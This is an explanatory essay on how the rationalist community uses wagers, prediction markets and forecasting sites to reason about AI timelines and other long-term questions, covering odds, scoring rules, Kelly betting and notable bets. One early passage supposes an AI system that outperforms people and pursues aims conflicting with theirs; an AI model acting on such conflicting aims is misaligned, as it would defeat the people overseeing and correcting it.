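# How the rationalist community uses bets and prediction markets to reason about AI and other long-term questions

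## Who are the rationalists, and what is a bet on a belief?

The rationalist community is a loose intellectual movement that grew up around a few blogs in the 2000s and 2010s, chiefly Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members study how people reason badly and try to do better. They like to state beliefs as probabilities, such as 30%, where most people would say "maybe". Many also bet money on these estimates, through public wagers with one another and prediction markets (markets in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens), and post forecasts on websites that score them. Some of their best-known bets concern when powerful artificial intelligence will arrive and whether humanity will survive it.

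### The community and its central questions

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began a group blog called Overcoming Bias. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes its theme as how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and seeded it with a long series of his own essays. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote there, started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. The community has no clear boundary, but its physical centre is the San Francisco Bay Area. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Both communities have a habit of betting on beliefs. According to *Betting*, a page on the EA Forum, effective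 altruism's main discussion site, people offer bets to show how strongly they hold a view or to find the point on which a disagreement depends.

The rationalist community was concerned with AI from the start. Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to work on it. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he made less progress on AI safety research than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills it requires, hoping to find and train others to do it.

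The underlying worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. If an AI system outperforms people at nearly everything and pursues aims that conflict with theirs, they may get no second chance to correct it. Effective altruists compare causes by how much is at stake, and this threat ranks very high because it affects everyone alive and all later generations. The date matters too, since a person who expects such AI in five years will choose a different career, and give money differently, from one who expects it in fifty. Three terms recur in these debates. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each bet defines it differently. AI timelines are estimates of when AGI or something like it will arrive. A person's p(doom) is the probability she gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe.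 *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the people who work on these risks, lists AI forecasting as one of four activities that hold their community together, along with online community-building, safety research and prize competitions.

Neither question has a record of past cases. Nobody can look up how often civilisations survive AGI, so two people can argue about it for years without either having to concede. A bet sets a date and a test for resolving the argument, which is partly why LessWrong's members regard betting on one's beliefs as a virtue.

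### How odds and prices express a probability

Suppose Ann thinks that an AI system will write a prize-winning novel by the end of 2030, and Ben doubts it. Before they can bet, they have to operationalise the claim, which means turning it into something an outsider could judge true or false. They must decide, for example, which prizes count and how much editing a human may do. Their written answers are the resolution criteria, which can have unintended results. In January 2026, one market let people bet on whether Iran's supreme leader would soon be out of power, and its rules covered any case in which something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander wondered whether being stuck in an elevator for half an hour would qualify.

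Say Ann and Ben settle their wording, and Ann stakes $1 against Ben's $4. Ann gains $4 if she is right and loses $1 if she is wrong. The bet is fair, in the sense that neither side expects a profit, at the probability *p* for which

4*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1/5.

This 20% is the bet's implied probability. In general, a person who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose Ann privately believes the probability is 40% and Ben believes it is 5%. Ann expects to gain 0.4 × $4 − 0.6 × $1 = $1.00, and Ben expects to gain 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $4 = $0.75, so they agree to the bet. Any implied probability between 5% and 40% would have suited them both. An onlooker learns only that Ann's probability is above 20% and Ben's is below it, and can't infer even that if Ben is betting for the publicity or Ann suspects he will never pay.

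A market with many traders can do better. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the novel wins its prize and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 23 cents. A buyer risks 23 cents to gain 77, so the price implies a 23% chance of winning. Carla thinks the chance is 35%, which makes the contract worth 35 cents to her. She buys, and the price rises. Dan thinks the chance is 15%, so he buys the opposite contract, which costs 77 cents and is worth 85 cents to him, and this pushes the price back down. Trading settles when nobody with money to spare thinks the price is wrong enough to be worth trading on, and people read that price as a pooled probability.

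Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, explained how a bank could issue such contracts. The bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth "$10 if rain Monday" and the other "$10 if not rain". Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer keeps the coupon she prefers and sells the other. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. The bank can also pay interest on the $10 until the question is settled, which matters much more for a question that takes thirty years than for Monday's weather.

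Thin markets are a harder problem. They have little liquidity, which means people can't trade much without moving the price. An obscure question may attract only three traders, who are never online together. Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and to sell. *Idea Futures*, his 1992 article for the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, describes a tabletop version. Red chips will be worth $10 if a claim proves true. A pencil lies between 5 and 6 on a scale, so anyone may buy a red chip for $6 or sell one for $5. After a purchase the pencil moves up a notch, and the next chip costs $7. A better-informed player keeps buying until the price reaches her estimate of the chip's value. Her profit comes from whoever funded the market maker, so a sponsor can pay for information on a question by subsidising its market.

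### How to grade a forecaster

A single probability is hard to grade. If Ann says the novel has a 40% chance of winning and it wins, she was neither right nor wrong. Over many forecasts, though, one can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance should have happened.

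Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. If five of ten questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% to all ten is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which outcomes are more likely. A second forecaster gives 80% to five of the questions, four of which resolve "yes", and 20% to the other five, one of which does. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she knows much more. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.5² = 0.25 on every question. The second scores 0.2² = 0.04 on the eight questions where she leaned the right way and 0.8² = 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16.

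The score also rewards honest reporting. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 100% instead, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Whatever probability she believes, her expected penalty is smallest when she reports that probability.

A forecaster's score means little on its own, because questions differ in difficulty. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so the only sound test is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Tournaments of that kind produced the term superforecaster, for a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. These tournaments favour short-term questions, because a forecaster can build a record on next month's elections fairly quickly, while a record on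 the arrival of AGI would take several lifetimes.

### Four instruments

Rationalists use four different devices to attach numbers to beliefs.

| Instrument | What a participant risks | What an outsider can read from it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private wager | Her own money and, if the bet is public, some reputation | A limit on each bettor's probability | Two bloggers who agree terms in a comment thread |
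| Play-money market | Tokens and standing on the site | A price that moves with each trade | Manifold |
| Real-money market | Cash | A price that moves with each trade | Polymarket, Kalshi |
| Forecasting platform | A score | A combined estimate from many people | Metaculus |

Two people can bet privately on anything they can define, so private wagers are well suited to strange or distant claims. Their particular weakness is counterparty risk, the risk that the loser does not pay. Over twenty years, the loser may well go bankrupt or die. Play-money markets avoid most gambling law and let ordinary users write the questions, but tokens give people little reason to do research. In the 1990s, Hanson thought the odds in such games were often too optimistic, though good for play money, and that real money would do much better.

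Betting with real money attracts people who study a question for profit, but it also ties up their savings until the question settles and gives the operator a reason to host whatever attracts the most trading. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid both problems. A Metaculus user can give an event in 2060 a 3% probability without tying up any money, although she loses only points if she is careless.

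It is less clear than Hanson expected whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. In Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus examined thousands of contracts on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi and tried to compare their accuracy with that of Manifold and Metaculus, but the sites had too few questions in common to show which were more accurate. On Polymarket and Kalshi, markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that ran for 90 days or longer.

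### From five metals to billions of dollars a month

Later bettors hold up a 1980 bet on metal prices as a model. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted catastrophe from population growth, and the economist Julian Simon challenged him to name any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, and the two sides agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices ten years later. If the basket had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference; if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

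The result was clear, but it covered only five metals over one decade. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Simon would have won in only 38.4% of them. The choice of measure mattered as much as the dates, and each man could find a fair-sounding bet that he would win. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen trends, including temperature, fertile cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused because he considered these indirect measures of human welfare, like betting on the state of the running track instead of the athletes' times. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen.

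Hanson wanted to turn such one-off challenges into an institution. He dates the idea to autumn 1988 on his web page, also titled *Idea Futures*. He later found out that the economist Edward Leamer had published something similar in 1986, which he acknowledged in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* on Overcoming Bias. In the 1990 paper, Hanson complained that universities reward scholars for being popular and telling a good story, and hardly at all for being right. He proposed open betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Journalists and officials would treat the odds as the current expert consensus, and anyone who made a fuss about a claim could expect others to ask how much she had staked on it.

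One of his illustrations is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With a market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1-to-4 odds, to be judged a century later, asserting at least a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents could not have changed those odds by ignoring or ridiculing him, only by betting against him, and each further bet would have given them a reason to look at his evidence again.

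In another illustration, a foundation funds research without having to decide which scientists deserve a grant. It subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, and a laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment that all but rules out a high value. The laboratory quietly bets against the high value while its market price is still 4%, publishes the result, and sells its position once the price has dropped to 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000.

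All this depends on disputes eventually ending, and Hanson argued that most scientific ones do. He also noticed awkward cases. In 1990 he wrote that few people would bet on the claim that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, "even if they believed it". His 1992 list of likely objections includes a claim that nuclear war will destroy 90% of the world. These cases closely resemble the questions that rationalists now ask about AI, where a correct bettor may be unable to enjoy her winnings or may have no use for them. The 1992 article opens with examples of questions he hoped markets would answer, including when "A.I.s" would be "bucking for my job". He appealed to *Extropy*'s readers to help build the system because he thought only people unhappy with the existing experts would bother.

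Hanson ran a small market at the software company Xanadu, where, as he recalls in Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, staff bet on whether a device of under one litre would produce net power from cold fusion by January 1991. According to The Times of India (1998), the Alberta Research Council agreed in 1993 to fund a public version, which opened in autumn 1994 and was renamed Foresight Exchange two years later. It used play money because American law forbade nearly all such betting, and it let players write their own claims. By the time Hanson described it on his web page, over 1,500 people were trading on more than 200 questions. He also wanted markets to be used in science, which happened later and on a modest scale, when economists at the Stockholm School of Economics set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. According to Marginal Revolution's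 *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the experiment grew out of a conversation over drinks. Anna Dreber wondered how good her instincts were about a doubtful study, and her roommate, Thomas Pfeiffer, mentioned Hanson's paper.

Other sites followed. Long Bets, a project the Long Now Foundation started in the early 2000s, hosts public wagers on long-term questions with charitable money at stake. In October 2009, a few months after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky wrote a post introducing its readers to PredictionBook, where users record predictions with probabilities and check their calibration. LessWrong's *Betting* page still lists the post. Metaculus has collected forecasts for more than ten years. Manifold, which started in the early 2020s, revived the Foresight Exchange's combination of play money and user-written questions, and its community meets at a forecasting conference called Manifest.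 The 2024 conference caused a dispute among rationalists and effective altruists because the speakers included people with links to race science, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistemic & Forecasting Organizations*.

The real-money sites have meanwhile grown much larger than all of this. According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), Polymarket and Kalshi together handled $0.8 billion of trades in July 2024, $2.0 billion a year later and $53.0 billion in July 2026, most of it on sport. They handled another $47 billion in August 2026, after the football World Cup had ended.

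## Why is betting on beliefs a norm, and what are its rules?

Rationalists bet partly because they think anyone who states a probability should either be willing to stake money on it or reconsider the number. Most people who trade on Polymarket or Kalshi do it to make money or to enjoy a match more.

### "Bet or update"

The norm's slogan is "bet or update", where updating means changing a probability in response to evidence. The argument for the norm has four steps.

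1. A person who gives a claim an 80% probability expects to profit from backing it at any implied probability below 80%.
2. A person who expects to profit from a bet has a reason to take it.
3. So if she turns the bet down, either she never really held the 80% belief or the offer has made her doubt it.
4. In both cases she should lower her probability until the bet no longer looks profitable.

LessWrong's members state roughly this rule on the site's page about betting but allow exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other person will pay.

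Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Kelly Bet or Update?* (2020) how the slogan "bet or update" reconciles two ideas that rationalists already held. One is that a probability is a willingness to bet. The other, from the game theorist Robert Aumann, is that honest, rational people who know each other's opinions shouldn't go on disagreeing, because each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. Under "bet or update", two people may settle a disagreement by moving towards each other's opinions, but if they won't, they should bet.

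The LessWrong user cousin_it, who wrote a post on the rule in 2017, gave a counterexample to the fourth step in a comment on Demski's essay. A pot of gold lies behind one of a million doors. A host picks the right door and two random ones, points to one of the three, and offers an even bet that the gold is behind it. A sensible player refuses, since she would lose two times in three. Yet her probability for that door should rise from one in a million to one in three. Another commenter pointed out that if the host uses his knowledge of where the gold is to decide what to offer, her probability should drop to almost zero, because he would only offer bets he expected to win. How far to update, and in which direction, depends on why the other person made the offer. The rule works best when the person offering the bet lets the other take either side.

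### A tax on bullshit

The best-known defence of the norm arose from a dispute over the 2012 American presidential election. That autumn Nate Silver, who forecast elections for The New York Times, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was even and called Silver a joke. Silver offered to bet him $1,000, later $2,000, that Obama would win, with the money going to the American Red Cross. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, the Times's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, thought the offer was a bad idea because it would help critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan.

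The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* that Sullivan had it backwards. Silver could have let a coin flip choose his side instead of backing Obama, because at the odds his own model implied, he should have been happy with either side of a modest bet. Tabarrok wanted the newspaper to go further. It would bet part of Silver's salary at those odds on a randomly chosen side and tell him which side only after the election, so he would have no reason to favour either candidate. A bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

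The coin toss removes the bias, but it also removes most of the penalty for exaggerating. Suppose Silver had published 80% while privately believing 60%, and that a contract paid $1 if its candidate won. If the coin gave him Obama's side, he would pay 80 cents for a contract he thought was worth 60. If it gave him Romney's, he would pay 20 cents for one he thought was worth 40. On average, he would lose nothing by exaggerating. Letting opponents choose the side is what keeps a forecaster honest. A critic who also believed 60% would leave Silver with Obama's side, and he would then expect to lose 20 cents a contract.

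The economist Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, worried that the norm would tax ideas in general. His colleague Bryan Caplan, who thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet on their views, replied in Econlib (2009). Caplan first thought the norm would tax only false ideas, then conceded that it would tax thinking out loud, and finally settled on thinking out loud "and then refusing to back down" when listeners object. This is a fair reply where people can retract a remark without embarrassment, but many people can't do that.

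A challenge to bet can also be a way to avoid an argument. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Barkley Rosser described Greg Mankiw's offer to bet Paul Krugman on the Obama administration's growth forecast. Krugman might well have believed that the stimulus would work but that the official forecast was too optimistic, so little could be inferred from his silence. Rosser called such challenges macho posturing. Others in the thread replied that ordinary public debate is just as much a contest for status, and that Krugman could have proposed a better bet.

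### Honest reasons to refuse

The second step, from expecting a profit to having a reason to bet, ignores everything a person cares about besides expected profit. Before the 2024 presidential election, the economist Scott Sumner gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, while he recalls betting markets giving Trump 60% to 65%. Sumner didn't bet, but the reasons he gave on Econlib cast no doubt on his estimate. He said that a small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account, and that a large bet would have risked money he shares with his wife. He also dislikes taking money from friends and wouldn't trust strangers to pay.

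How much should someone in his position have bet, if money were all that mattered? The usual answer is the Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956. *The Kelly Criterion*, an explanation hosted at Stanford, uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a casino that pays even money. A player with $100 who stakes $1 on each of 300 tosses expects to make $60. If she stakes everything each time, her first tail ruins her. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. If *p* is her probability of winning and *b* is the bet's implied probability, the fraction of her money to stake is

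(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For the coin, this is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. A player who always stakes 20% turns her $100 into about $42,000 if she gets the average result of 180 heads and 120 tails.

Under the same formula, Sumner would have staked between 29% and 38% of his savings on Trump. Demski noted that such stakes feel reckless and are far from the small sums rationalists bet with friends. He saw some merit in small bets, because losing one stings enough to teach a lesson and the stakes are too low to give anyone a serious motive to sabotage a project they have bet against. But he argued that, in terms of expected value, making small bets is almost the same as not betting. People who think a probability is a willingness to bet ought to be willing to bet substantial sums, as his "Kelly bet or update" would require.

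Many professional investors bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. A reader showed Demski that this is equivalent to moving part of the way towards the market's opinion. If someone believes 80% when the odds imply 55%, the full Kelly stake is 56% of her money. If she stakes half of that, she is making the same bet as a full Kelly bettor who believes 67.5%, the midpoint. By this logic, a rationalist who says 80% and bets $20 is acting as if she had almost entirely accepted the other side's odds.

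That inference holds only for people who value each doubling of their wealth equally. Demski himself argued in a later post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, that the best case for the criterion rests on this assumption. Readers also objected to large stakes because several bets can fail together and a big enough prize tempts people to cheat. Demski wasn't ready to risk his savings either. As a compromise, he proposed setting aside a betting fund of, say, $100, always betting the Kelly amount from it, and never adding money to it. The size of the fund would then show how well its owner had bet.

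Another danger is that the person proposing a bet knows something the other side doesn't. *Never Go Full Kelly*, another LessWrong post, advises bettors to update their beliefs based on the odds the other side will accept before they work out a stake. A commenter on Econlib (2021) made three or four bets with his brother as a teenager, on matters of fact about which he felt completely certain, and lost them all. He lost less than $10 and learned that he was overconfident and that his brother was usually right when he was willing to bet.

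Wealth matters too, because it affects both the odds and who can afford to bet. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) works out the terms on which two Kelly bettors would agree. The implied probability they settle on is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If each has $50 and they assign an event probabilities of 80% and 50%, they settle on the plain average, 65%, and the more confident bettor stakes $21.43. If the more confident bettor had $950 and the other $50, they would settle on 78.5%. An onlooker who took that figure as the pair's combined judgment would mostly be seeing the richer bettor's belief.

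### What a betting record shows

In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan grants that most single bets are only slightly informative. Silver gave Obama a 73.6% chance of winning in 2012 and Scarborough called the race even, so Obama's victory was only about one and a half times as likely on Silver's forecast as on Scarborough's. Caplan finds a record of many bets more informative. He had by then won 14 bets out of 14, and he compares this to a tennis ranking, which nobody reaches by luck. He thinks a record counts for most when the bettor keeps what he calls the Bettors' Oath, a promise to bet on any public statement or else retract it. Without the oath, a pundit can bet only on what he is sure of and bluster about the rest. By January 2021 Caplan expected to reach 22 out of 22, though he later lost a bet about AI.

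Luck is a poor explanation for Caplan's record, because someone guessing at random would win 14 even bets in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. Good judgment could explain it, and so could finding opponents who accepted bad terms. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each bet would have a 23% chance of winning 14 in a row. Readers of his Econlib posts pointed out that he usually bets on things staying roughly as they are and finds people who will give him even odds. One reader, who had worked at a hedge fund, warned that such bets bring small, steady gains until one loss wipes them out. Sumner thought many of Caplan's opponents had taken foolish positions, but also that Caplan had done slightly better than Sumner would have.

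Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, raised a more basic objection. If Caplan really knew more than other people, he could make a fortune in the financial markets instead of making friendly wagers. In 2009 Cowen had suggested that a scholar's investments are her real bets and asked whether she should have to publish them. Caplan replied that an index fund is a bet on many things at once, such as economic policy and investors' appetite for risk, and only on how they affect share prices. A wager can isolate one question. In 2021 he gave the example of predicting that unemployment will fall to 4% within a year. If the stock market already expects this, buying shares would earn him no unusual return, but he could still profit by betting against someone who disagrees.

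This answers Cowen's charge of inconsistency, but it also limits what we can conclude from Caplan's betting record. If the market already agrees with Caplan, winning shows that his opponent ignored available information. That helps readers choose between the two pundits, but it isn't evidence that Caplan can improve on a market price. One of his readers suggested a better test, which Scott Alexander had already used. The forecaster publishes 50 or 100 predictions at the start of the year, with a probability for each, and later scores them all. This requires no opponent, so a forecaster can't do well by finding a weak one.

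Cowen also thought winning a bet puts people in a celebratory mood, which makes them worse at discussion and at examining themselves. Caplan answered that nobody has time to hear every commentator, so ranking them by accuracy is worth some gloating.

Few people bet on their beliefs. When someone asked in 2013 why supporters of betting don't bet more, Caplan said that getting people who are wrong to bet is like pulling teeth. Carden (2013), an economist who reported the exchange, offered to bet that public intellectuals would have a betting norm within ten years, but he first needed somebody to define the norm. Effective altruists rarely bet either. Sempere (2023), in *Use of “I’d bet” on the EA Forum is mostly metaphorical*, found that people there seldom meant the phrase literally. He offered to judge the next ten bets that anyone brought to him.

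### Fair odds: the Even Odds method

Two people who want to bet have to choose odds between their probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks a rocket has an 80% chance of launching on schedule, and Ben thinks 30%. They might set the odds at the average, 55%, so that Ann stakes $55 to win $45. But if Ann hears Ben's number first, she can pretend to believe 50%. The average falls to 40%, and she could win $82.50 with the same $55 stake.

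In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant posted a method on LessWrong called Even Odds, which makes lying unprofitable. The bettors first agree on a scale *d*, the most either could ever lose. If Ann reports *p* and Ben reports *r*, then

Ann stakes *d*(*p*² − *r*²), and Ben stakes *d*((1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)²).

With *d* = $100, Ann stakes 100 × (0.64 − 0.09) = $55 and Ben stakes 100 × (0.49 − 0.04) = $45. Ann expects to gain 0.8 × $45 − 0.2 × $55 = $25. Ben expects to gain 0.7 × $55 − 0.3 × $45 = $25. Garrabrant calls a bet fair when both sides expect the same profit, and under his method that profit is always *d*(*p* − *r*)².

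The formula is easier to understand through the Brier score. The forecaster with the higher, and therefore worse, score pays the other $100 times the difference. If the rocket launches on time, Ann's score is 0.2² = 0.04 and Ben's is 0.7² = 0.49, so Ben pays Ann $45. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.64 and 0.09, and Ann pays Ben $55. Ann can't affect Ben's score, so she does best by stating her honest probability, as she does whenever the Brier score is used.

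| Ann reports | Ann stakes | Ben stakes | Implied probability | Ann's expected gain, if she believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $16.00 | $24.00 | 40% | $16.00 |
| 60% | $27.00 | $33.00 | 45% | $21.00 |
| 80% | $55.00 | $45.00 | 55% | $25.00 |
| 95% | $81.25 | $48.75 | 62.5% | $22.75 |

If Ann pretends to believe 50%, she gets better odds but a much smaller bet, so her expected gain is lower than if she had been honest. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, describes how she can still profit from the lie. After claiming 50%, Ann says that $16 is hardly worth the trouble and proposes multiplying the stakes by 3.4. If Ben agrees, she risks about $55, as she would have if honest, but now stands to win $82.50. Her expected gain is about $55, more than double what honesty would have given her. Bettors can prevent this by fixing the scale before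 anyone names a probability and refusing all later changes.

The trick works because people look at odds and forget about stakes. In the post's poll, 34 people from two rationality chat groups were asked to imagine giving an event an 80% probability and to choose between two bets on it. The first bet risked 3 units to win 2, and the second risked 3 units to win 1, but they weren't told the size of a unit in either bet. Eighteen chose the first bet, eleven suspected a trick, and only five correctly answered that nobody can tell which bet is better without knowing the stakes. The second bet is worth more if its stake is over five times as large as the first's.

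### The working rules

Writing down the terms of a bet often ends the disagreement. In a comment on Demski's essay, a member of the team that runs LessWrong said the team disagreed about all sorts of things, but few of those disagreements were still strong enough to bet on once they had been defined in terms that could be checked. Defenders of the norm count this as a success, because people discover that they were talking past each other.

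If a dispute remains, the bettors need someone to settle it. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Alexander describes a standing offer by Saar Wilf, founder of the analysis site Rootclaim, to bet $100,000 on the site's conclusions. When the answer won't become clear with time, the two sides hold video debates before judges they have both approved. Peter Miller, a reader of Alexander's blog, accepted the challenge on the origin of COVID-19. Two judges each controlled $50,000 of the money, and the debates lasted 17 hours. Wilf's similar bet with Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, had meanwhile been stuck for a year on the choice of judges.

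Bettors should also decide in advance whether to settle by the letter of the terms or their spirit. According to Astral Codex Ten, traders on the large markets call someone who foresaw events correctly but lost on the wording a "rulescuck". 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that people had bet more than $6 million on Polymarket that AI would be Time magazine's Person of the Year. The magazine chose the "Architects of AI", and both Polymarket and Kalshi ruled that bets on "AI" had lost. Two friends could have agreed that this was close enough, but a market with thousands of strangers has a greater need for literal rules, since anyone who loses by a loose reading will complain that the operator changed the bet.

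Bettors can trust each other to pay, have a third party hold the stakes in escrow, or arrange payment in advance. Trust is cheapest, but the loser may not pay. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted a £500 wager from John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat. Wallace demonstrated the Earth's curvature along six miles of canal, and the two men ended up in court over the money, according to Skeptic magazine. Courts often refuse to enforce gambling debts, and the wager may be illegal. In 2022 a LessWrong user asked how to hold "rationalist bets" legally in California. Some bettors send the winnings to charity, partly because of these legal problems.

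In 2020 Demski proposed bets with a mandatory post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong. Bettors earn respect by conceding early, as Matthew Barnett did in 2023 with a bet on AI timelines.

Rationalists disagree about whether to announce bets. The forecaster Ege Erdil argued against it in *Should you announce your bets publicly?* (2023), having noticed public bets that made no financial sense. In one, a man agreed to buy a bitcoin for $1 million in 90 days, to show that he expected its price to pass that level, although he could have bought one immediately for about $30,000. Erdil thought such bettors were paying for publicity, so their odds were a poor guide to what they believed. He also thought public contests favoured whoever could afford to lose the most. He recommended anonymous bets, judged by a trusted third party.

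Alexander did something close to this. In *Open Thread 446*, from August 2026, he revealed that he had won $250,000 from one or more people who thought COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. They had bet that two more years of evidence would shift polls of superforecasters to that view, and it did not. He had kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the result. He also admitted that he was betting at least as much on the general rule that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event as on the origin of the virus. So even an opponent who knew the exact odds couldn't have inferred Alexander's opinion of the laboratory theory from them.

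### The UFO bets

In June 2023 an anonymous newcomer to LessWrong, RatsWrongAboutUAP, tried out the norm by offering the site's members bets on UFOs. ("UAP", for unidentified anomalous phenomena, is the official American term for them.) The user thought that members were overconfident that every sighting has an ordinary explanation, and proposed to pay them between $5,000 and $10,000 in total, immediately. In return, each member who accepted would promise to pay back a much larger sum if, within five years, they came to think it more likely than not that something beyond current understanding was behind at least one case. Aliens, time travel or a lost civilisation would all count.

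Nine people soon took a total of $4,864. One received about $2,000 and promised to pay $100,000 if they lost. Those odds of 50 to 1 imply a probability of just under 2%. The user then raised the minimum to 150 to 1, or about 0.7%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted those odds, staking $150,000 against $1,000. He limited his bet to UFOs seen before 19 July 2023, so that he wouldn't owe money for strange machines that a secret AI project might build later. He praised his opponent for showing so clearly that the disagreement was real.

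Paying in advance put all the counterparty risk on the believer, who knowingly accepted it and trusted members with a reputation on the site to keep their word. It also helped counter the suspicion that the offer was a stunt. One commenter initially thought there was at most a 15% chance of a significant payment. He raised his estimate that the offer was genuine to 70% when an established member confirmed that the money had arrived, and moved towards 85% after further payments.

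The long odds made betting difficult for the doubters. Someone with $150,000 would hardly notice winning another $1,000, but losing the $150,000 could ruin him. One reader suggested that both sides stake $1,000 and adjust the chance of payment instead. A winning doubter would collect with a probability of 0.66%, and a winning believer with a probability of 99.33%. Another reader wanted to take part but lived on a welfare benefit that he would lose if his savings passed $2,000.

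Under the bet's wording, the believer would win if a doubter's probability rose above 50% at any point in the five years, even if it soon fell back. One reader imagined a false White House announcement that fooled everyone for a day. Another replied that a consistent doubter has little to fear. If she now gives the strange explanations 0.5%, the chance that she will ever reach 50% can be at most 1%, because otherwise her present figure would already be too low. That limit leaves her a comfortable margin at 50 to 1 but may not at 150 to 1, which is a reason to accept only the first offer. The believer agreed to allow a month for any excitement to settle.

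Imitators had more difficulty. *Yet more UFO betting put up or shut up*, posted by a different user in August 2023, offered a three-year bet at 150 to 1, improving to 100 to 1 for people who could document their assets and 75 to 1 for those who would put their stake in escrow. A reader objected that locking up $75,000 for three years to earn $1,000 is a terrible investment even for someone certain to win. The return would be less than half a percent a year. In November 2024, *Another UFO bet* offered 50 to 1 with proof of funds and adopted Yudkowsky's rules for any point left unclear.

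All these bets rely on the honesty of the person who would have to pay, since that person's own belief decides who wins. Caplan made a similar bet with Robin Hanson, described in Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021). Hanson paid $10 in advance, and if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth in their lifetimes, he will owe Hanson $10,000, growing by 5% a year. Caplan says Hanson agreed because they are best friends. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic, and the astronomer Avi Loeb chose outside judges for their $1,000 bet on the same question. Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society confirm a discovery by the end of 2030.

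The first LessWrong bets run until the summer of 2028, and so far the doubters have had little reason to worry. In May 2026 the Pentagon released a batch of its UFO files, which a sceptical blogger called boring in *Pentagon Releases More Boring UFO Videos* (2026).

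## How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

Someone who bets in the usual way that AI will kill everyone has to pay if she is wrong, but nobody will be left to pay her if she is right, so no odds make the bet worth taking. To get around this, the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts, and if people are still around on an agreed date, she returns it with a premium. Rationalists have made several of these prepaid doomsday bets, mostly for small sums, and have argued since 2007 about whether such bets mean anything.

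### Gold and "uninsurance"

Yudkowsky proposed the first version in an August 2007 post called *The Apocalypse Bet*. He had just seen an opinion poll on the date of the Singularity, when machine intelligence overtakes ours and transforms the world. He thought the poll was worthless and wondered how a prediction market could do better, given that the event might destroy the market. He suggested betting on when money would stop mattering. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects this in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and then the first pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Whoever has the right date comes out ahead. The bet can't distinguish extinction from a paradise where nobody needs gold, and Yudkowsky meant it to cover both.

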